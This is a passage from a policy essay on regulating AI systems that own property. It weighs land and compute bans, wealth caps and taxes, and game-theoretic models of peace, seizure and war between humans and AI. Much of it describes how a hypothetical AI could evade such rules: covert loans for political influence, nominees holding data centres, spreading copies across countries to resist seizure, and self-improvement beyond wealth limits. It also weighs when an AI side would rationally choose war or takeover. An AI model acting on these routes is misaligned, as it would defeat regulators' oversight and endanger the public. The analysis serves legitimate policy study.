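A fixed cap on chip ownership would be milder than a ban. If the system could own up to 1,000 chips, it could keep itself running at a modest level and rent more when it had work for them. Once it reached the cap, though, it would have to put any further wealth into other assets, as with a fixed cap on land.

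### If AI systems could not buy weapons or political influence

Salib and Goldstein propose a duty against investing in weapons or political influence, which would restrict how a system spends its money. The enzyme system could still own land, chips and shares, so the duty would not push much of its wealth into other assets. The system would look for other ways to get the same influence.

An AI system might hold loans instead. Suppose the law forbids it to give $10 million to a political campaign. It could lend $10 million without interest to a newspaper that supports the campaign's candidate. If it could have earned 5% elsewhere, the loan costs it $500,000 a year in lost earnings, and it gets the $10 million back at the end. Its accounts would show an ordinary loan to a media company.

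An AI system could also buy shares in a company that lobbies, or offer a minister's relative a job. In the United States, companies can spend freely on their own political advertising because the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision of 2010 protected such spending as speech. A ban that covered AI systems but not the companies they part-owned would therefore leave a large gap. A ban on open political spending might also encourage private favours that voters would find harder to see, like the board seats that Chinese firms in Thailand gave to generals.

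Military spending is easier to define when it buys weapons than when it buys things that also have civilian uses. A law can list missiles and explosives, and officials already license many of their sales. But a drone that inspects crops can also carry a bomb, and research on defending computer networks can help someone attack them. Some equipment in the enzyme system's own laboratory might help to make harmful proteins as well as useful ones. Banning this equipment would put the system out of business, so officials would have to watch how the system used it.

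### A wealth limit, a tax or disclosure?

A limit on total wealth solves some of these problems because it counts land, cash, loans and shares alike. If the limit were $10 million, the enzyme system could not avoid it by swapping fields for shares. But it could still divide its wealth among several systems, since ten systems with $10 million each would hold $100 million in total without any of them exceeding the limit.

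Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) describes this weakness in a related rule. Claudio Zucca, of the European Investment Bank, considers requiring each AI entity to keep enough capital to pay for harm it causes. Because a new entity costs almost nothing to create, owners can defeat the requirement by splitting their business among many entities that each hold very little capital. A wealth limit would work only if regulators could tell which systems belonged together and add up their holdings. Withholding the right to reproduce, as Salib and Goldstein propose, would make this easier.

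A system at its wealth limit would also have a reason to spend further income on things that did not count as wealth. The most worrying of these is its own training. Persecuted families may have invested in education because nobody could confiscate it, and an AI system might improve its abilities because they did not count towards the limit. A wealth limit without a restriction on self-improvement could therefore make AI systems more capable, even though it was meant to limit their power.

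A tax at the same rate on all wealth would do less to change what systems held. If farmland returns 6% and shares return 5%, a 2% tax reduces these returns to 4% and 3%, and land is still the better investment. A tax on compute alone would change what systems held only if it were high enough. If owning chips returns 12% and the next best investment returns 8%, a system would keep its chips under a 3% tax, which leaves a 9% return, but sell them under a 5% tax, which leaves 7%. Unlike a ban, the lower tax would raise money without making every system rent its chips.

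How easily an AI system could avoid a levy on compute would depend on what was taxed. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) includes a clause, drafted by AI agents, under which each agent would voluntarily contribute 2% of its idle compute to a shared pool. If a government made this contribution compulsory, a system could avoid it by keeping its chips busy with pointless calculations. A tax on all the chips a system owned or rented would be harder to avoid.

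Disclosure duties would let a system choose its assets, but regulators would know what it had chosen. They might notice that one system had lent to twenty data centres, or that a newspaper had received an interest-free loan just before an election. Disclosure is therefore useful alongside every other rule, although it prevents nothing by itself. It would be most reliable for data centres and listed shares, and least reliable for assets held through nominees who had agreed to keep quiet.

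The table assumes that regulators enforce each rule but do not close the gaps in it.

| Rule | Substitution it permits | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on owning land | Almost complete, through shares and loans | Companies that own land |
| Ban on owning compute | Considerable, but the system depends on its landlord | Renting, advance contracts and nominees |
| Fixed cap on owned compute | Complete for wealth above the cap | The same as for a ban, once the system reaches the cap |
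| Ban on political and military spending | Little change in assets; influence takes other forms | Favours, friendly companies and dual-use technology |
| Limit on total wealth | None between the assets it counts | Extra copies, nominees and self-improvement |
| Equal tax on all wealth | Little, if officials value every asset correctly | Undervalued or hidden assets |
| Disclosure duties | Complete, but visible | False reports and secret nominees |

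## Would restricted AI systems be more powerful, more resented or easier to expropriate?

We can only infer the answers from the history of human minorities and from bargaining theory. Suppose the law lets AI systems keep money, contracts and shares but reserves data centres and chips for people and companies. The enzyme designer with $100 million of savings would be rich, but it would have to rent all the hardware it runs on.

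### Would they be more powerful?

Middleman minorities got good terms from rulers when the ruler needed their business and they could take it elsewhere. AI systems might meet both conditions, and their money and weights can cross borders. But the enzyme designer's bargaining power would depend on who controlled whether it could leave, because its landlord would have to release the weights and a government could forbid their export, much as Henry III forbade Jewish lenders to leave England.

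The system could also use its money to get forbidden things through other people. Suppose it pays a nominee to hold a $50 million data centre. Courts generally refuse to enforce agreements made to evade the law, so the system could not sue the nominee if he kept the building. It would have to pay him enough that he would earn more by keeping the agreement than by stealing. The premium would be $5 million a year if he would lose ten years of work for AI systems by stealing, and $50 million if he would lose only one.

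Even a premium of $5 million a year is 10% of the building's value. If the data centre returns 12% a year, the system keeps only 2%, less than it could earn on ordinary shares. A system that only wanted profit would probably obey the ban, but one that wanted compute to gain power might pay the premium anyway.

#### Copies instead of cousins

The lower premium works only if AI systems warn one another about dishonest nominees, as Greif thought the Maghribi traders did about dishonest agents. Copies of one system might do this without family ties. Salib and Goldstein suggest that if copies have identical goals and can coordinate, they are best treated as a single decision-maker, even if there are millions. A loan between copies would then carry no risk of betrayal.

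Identical goals are a lot to assume, though, because two copies of one model may work for rival companies, each trying to win the same contract for its own client. A copy would also need to know that a program claiming to be its twin was one, and that nobody had retrained it. A Hokkien rubber dealer could ask about a stranger in his home village, but an AI system would need technical proof of which weights the other program was running. The owners of the hardware would probably have to supply that proof.

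Copies also share weaknesses. A hidden instruction that tricks one copy into paying a thief will probably trick the others, whereas most merchant families include somebody who is harder to fool.

#### People as a landed aristocracy

Over a longer period, commercial wealth could overtake the assets that people had reserved for themselves. Before the Industrial Revolution, landed aristocracies owned most of the capital in many countries and controlled politics, so they were very well placed to own the new economy. Industrialists still overtook them over the next 100 to 200 years, often peacefully. People who kept all the land and data centres while AI systems built new businesses might decline in the same way.

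Most of the growth came from factories, canals and railways, many of which belonged to newcomers. Landowners also had trouble charging these newcomers the full value of the land. A landlord knows roughly what a field yields, so he can set a rent that takes nearly all of a farmer's surplus, but he doesn't know what a factory on the same ground will earn. Similarly, the enzyme designer's landlord could measure how much electricity the system used but not what its next enzyme would be worth. If he asked too much, the system could rent from someone else.

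Even if AI systems capture only a small part of the growth on people's wealth, the human share of all wealth shrinks every period. Suppose people own everything at first and all wealth doubles each period. AI systems capture a tenth of the growth on what people own and keep all the growth on what they own themselves. After *n* periods, the human share is 0.95ⁿ, or about 60% after ten periods. By then people would be about 613 times as rich as at the start, so losing their dominant position would not make them poor.

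This calculation assumes that AI systems can invest in whatever grows fastest. Reserving compute for people would slow AI systems down and protect people's position, but only while compute limited growth, and nobody knows how long that would be. Many aristocrats kept their land and lost power anyway because land came to matter less. The comparison also leaves out that industrialists could eventually vote and sit in parliament, whereas AI systems without political rights would have to rely on their money.

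### Would people resent them?

A minority's occupation seems to affect the danger it faces more than its wealth does. In the Pale, debts and grain sold on credit made pogroms more likely in a crisis, while trade in other goods did not. A ban on owning land or compute could therefore put AI systems in more danger by pushing them towards lending, because the closest substitute for owning a farm or a data centre is often lending to someone who owns one.

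Modern credit might make this less dangerous than it was in a Russian village. The enzyme designer would probably buy bonds or lend through a bank. Its borrowers might never learn who held their debts, and they could not burn the records. But they could ask the government to shut the lender down. If a shutdown cancelled the debts, every borrower would gain, just as Simon de Montfort's supporters gained when he pardoned what they owed. Lawmakers could remove this motive by transferring the loans to a public fund after a shutdown, so that borrowers would still owe the same amount.

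AI systems might also employ people. Salib and Goldstein think an AI system could have reason to hire people even for work it does better itself. Their example is a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays an accountant $300 instead. An AI system could hire a server technician for the same reason.

However, hiring people might not make AI systems popular. The family firms that Bonacich studied often hired relatives, and an AI system could similarly use copies of itself. It would hire a person only where another copy cost more, and the people it didn't hire would see it as a competitor.

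#### Competition and replacement

Many Americans already worry about competition from AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 citizens in February and March 2026 and found that 41% of those with jobs worried about losing them or having their hours cut because of AI. About half opposed new data centres in their area, and 21% supported them. The share of Americans who say they are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026).

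People can use a service and still resent it. A Quinnipiac University (2026) poll found that 51% of Americans had used AI to research topics that interested them, and that 55% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives (Bloomberg Law, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026). The Rutgers survey found that 48% of people who used AI every day were worried about it. All these answers concern AI that companies own. A system that kept its own profits might attract more anger than a company does, but no one has been able to test this.

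It would often be easier to replace an AI system than a community of traders. The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support* (2026) describes a Johns Hopkins survey of 2,122 American adults, more than 73% of whom wanted a legal right to deal with a person in medicine, court, schools and benefits offices. A law granting that right would keep human substitutes available. Where no person could do the work, another AI system might. For example, a company could offer an AI system that designs enzymes, which it owned outright and did not have to pay. A system with property rights would be hard to replace only if it did better work than the unpaid ones.

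The enzyme designer could win some support by sharing its profits, as happened with the profits of trade in India's medieval ports. Salib and Goldstein cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. If the enzyme designer sold shares in its business to the public, a government seizure would cost more voters money. The trial is only loosely comparable, since it dealt with a conflict between people.

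#### What people think of AI ownership

Views on whether AI systems should own property are separate from views on AI in general. Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, asked 1,270 internet users about 11 rights for future AI systems and robots. Respondents opposed ten of them, including the right to hold assets, and supported only protection against cruel treatment. They became less opposed to all ten after reading a short text. The most effective text gave examples of non-human entities, such as companies, that already have legal rights.

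The survey is older than today's chatbots, so the overall level of support it found is probably out of date. The gap between support for protecting machines from cruelty and support for letting them own property may have persisted, because people can object to cruelty toward a machine without thinking it should own anything.

More recent surveys cover legal rights in general. Manoli (2024) reports that in 2023, 38% of American adults supported legal rights for sentient AI, and one in five thought some existing systems were sentient. Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights for advanced AI* (2025) covers 353 people who had used AI for emotional support. Of these, 38% favoured limited rights for some very advanced systems, 34% wanted no legal rights for any AI, 8% favoured rights similar to those of humans, and 20% were unsure. The difference between the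 two largest groups was within the margin of error of 6.8 points. The two surveys put different questions to different groups, so the matching 38% figures don't show whether opinion changed.

Human control has much wider support. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) reports that more than eight in ten of 1,004 likely voters backed human oversight of AI. The institute is a campaigning think tank, and its poll accompanied a declaration that calls for a ban on AI personhood, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). Someone could want an off-switch and still be willing to let AI systems own a little money, so the poll does not show how people would vote on ownership.

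### Would their property be easier to seize?

The enzyme designer could move its money faster than any merchant in history, but people could also stop the system more easily. A stablecoin issuer could freeze its funds, its landlord could refuse to renew its contract, and a judge could decline to enforce debts others owed it. Moving the money abroad would not solve this, because the system would still need somebody to run it.

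Human refugees can take their skills with them, so the soldiers who took over Asian shops in Uganda got the stock but not the owners' knowledge of the trade. An AI system's skill lies in its weights, and regulators would already hold a copy under the duties that Salib and Goldstein suggest. A government that seized the enzyme business could run that copy and perhaps keep the business going. This makes an AI business a more tempting target than a shop, although the copy might work badly or even sabotage its new owner.

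Officials may also have their own reasons to seize property. The historian Pieter Emmer, quoted by Salib and Goldstein, describes how the Portuguese Inquisition took the assets of merchants of Jewish descent and used them to find more victims. Lenders could not recover their money once a merchant was in prison, so foreigners grew reluctant to trade with the Portuguese at all. An agency that kept whatever it confiscated from AI systems would have a similar reason to find more offenders. Suppliers might then demand payment in advance even from systems that had broken no rules.

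#### When peace becomes a bad bargain

Salib and Goldstein illustrate the benefits of peace with an example in which humans and AI systems compete for a fixed stock of resources. War would destroy 20% of the stock, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side therefore expects 40% from war, so both are better off with any peaceful split that gives each more than 40%.

Their example assumes that both sides keep what they agree on. Suppose that peace gives the AI side 50%, but there is a probability *p* that humans will later take all of it. Its expected share is:

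50(1 − *p*)

This falls below 40 when *p* is more than 20%. If peace gives the AI side only 45%, the threshold falls to about 11%. In general, the threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the share expected from war to the share promised in peace.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Value of peace without seizure | Value of war | Risk of seizure at which war pays better |
|---|---|---|---|
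| Original example | 50 | 40 | Above 20% |
| Peace gives the AI side 45% | 45 | 40 | Above 11% |
| Peace gives the AI side 60% | 60 | 40 | Above 33% |
| The AI side has a 30% chance of winning | 50 | 24 | Above 52% |
| The AI side has a 60% chance of winning | 50 | 48 | Above 4% |
| War destroys 40% of resources | 50 | 30 | Above 40% |
| Trade makes total resources a quarter larger | 62.5 | 40 | Above 36% |
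| Humans would seize only half of the AI share | 50 | 40 | Above 40% |

The calculation also assumes that the AI side cannot fight back once a seizure begins. If it could, and expected to save 20% of total resources by fighting, the threshold in the original example would rise from 20% to 33%. Attitudes to risk matter too. When *p* is exactly 20%, peace gives an 80% chance of getting 50 and war gives a 50% chance of getting 80. Both average 40, but a cautious system would prefer peace.

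The most doubtful assumption is that AI systems act as one side. If they don't, the enzyme designer would have no chance of winning a war it started. It would more likely respond to insecurity by hiding money, holding more cash or moving to another country, as human minorities did.

A ban on owning compute would change how much both peace and war are worth to AI systems. Suppose AI systems that own their chips face a 10% risk of seizure and have an even chance of winning a war. Peace is worth 45 to them and war is worth 40. The ban raises the risk of seizure to 30%, so peace is worth 35. If the ban also cuts their chance of winning to 30%, war is worth 24, and they have more reason than before to keep the peace. But if it cuts their chance only to 45%, war is worth 36, and fighting pays slightly better than peace. The most dangerous restriction would therefore be one that makes AI systems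 less secure without making them much weaker.

### Is insecure ownership a useful safeguard?

Many people would consider it an advantage if AI property were easy to seize. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Sharing4Good, 2026) calls for powerful systems to have an off-switch and opposes designs that can copy themselves or resist shutdown. If an AI system began buying dangerous equipment, a government might prevent a disaster by freezing its money. And if giving AI systems property turned out badly, people could take it back more easily.

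Salib and Goldstein acknowledge a version of this worry. Once AI systems were trading, suing and owning businesses throughout the economy, people might find it very hard to agree to withdraw the systems' rights. They reply that an attempted takeover would quickly unite people against AI systems, and that overriding these rights is less morally serious if they were granted for human safety and human safety requires overriding them.

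This reply creates a problem for their own theory. If people could easily cancel the rights, AI systems would have less reason to rely on them, and *p* would rise. The theory can still work if AI systems expect to lose their property only after doing something seriously wrong, because peaceful systems would then have little to fear.

A threat of seizure deters misconduct only if systems that behave well are much less likely to lose their property. Suppose the enzyme designer has $100 million and could gain $10 million by breaking a rule. If the chance of seizure is 30% for systems that break the rule and 5% for those that obey it, breaking the rule costs an extra $25 million on average, so the system obeys. If obedient systems face a 25% chance, the extra cost is only $5 million and breaking the rule is profitable. Salib and Goldstein make the same point about shutdown. A system that expects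 people to switch it off whatever it does has nothing more to lose, but one that owns property can be fined in proportion to its offence.

People can also make war less attractive to AI systems without making property less secure. An off-switch would help even if it worked only some of the time, because an AI system planning an attack would have to allow for it. Salib and Goldstein also suggest a device that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI systems took over. Losing that production might hurt AI systems far more than people, since most everyday computing uses simpler hardware. In the bargaining example, both measures would lower the AI side's expected payoff from war.

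But anyone who could use the same off-switch freely could threaten to shut down the enzyme designer unless it handed over its savings. An independent court might have to approve each use except in an emergency, and AI systems would have to trust officials not to invent emergencies.

The argument for keeping AI property insecure is most convincing if property would let an AI system become too powerful for anyone to stop. Salib and Goldstein accept that this could happen if a moderately powerful system used its wealth to grow until it no longer feared a war or needed human workers. Granting it rights would then have postponed a conflict that people might have won earlier. Their proposed ban on unsupervised self-improvement would help only if regulators could detect violations.

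### Growth, shutdown and moral status

Rulers could often rob middleman minorities because the minorities were weak and likely to stay weak. People might attack AI systems because they expect them to become strong. Suppose the AI side would have a 20% chance of winning a war today and a 60% chance in five years, and that war at either time would destroy 20% of resources. Humans could expect 64% of the resources by fighting now. In five years, the AI side could expect 48% from war and would reject any smaller share, leaving humans with at most 52%. Humans would therefore do better by attacking now, even though both sides would prefer a lasting agreement.

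Salib and Goldstein call this a "Thucydides Trap", after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of Athens' growing power. They think trade offers a way out because it makes both sides richer. If five years of trade increased total resources from 100 to 125, the AI side would demand at least 60, leaving humans at most 65, barely more than the 64 they could expect from attacking immediately. Slower economic growth or a faster increase in AI power would bring back the reason to attack.

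Taking all the property of an AI system that pays for its own computing time would also come close to shutting it down. The Ho family arrived in Thailand with a wristwatch and rebuilt their business, but the AI system would stop running when its money was gone, unless somebody else paid. A person could restart it later from stored weights.

An AI system could partly protect itself against seizure by running copies in several countries. If the enzyme designer ran a copy in each of five countries and divided its savings equally among them, a seizure in one country would take a fifth of its savings and leave four copies running. Merchant families spread relatives across several ports for much the same reason. Withholding the right to reproduce, as Salib and Goldstein propose, would remove this protection and make a system more vulnerable to a single hostile government.

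Seizing an AI system's assets might be easier to defend politically because it is uncertain whether AI systems can suffer. Expelling a family and taking its home is plainly cruel, but many people would see an AI system's savings as an entry in a database. Respondents to the survey by Lima and colleagues opposed both cruelty to AI systems and letting them hold assets. People with those views might protest if a government deleted the enzyme designer, yet accept a tax that left it unable to pay for the chips it ran on.
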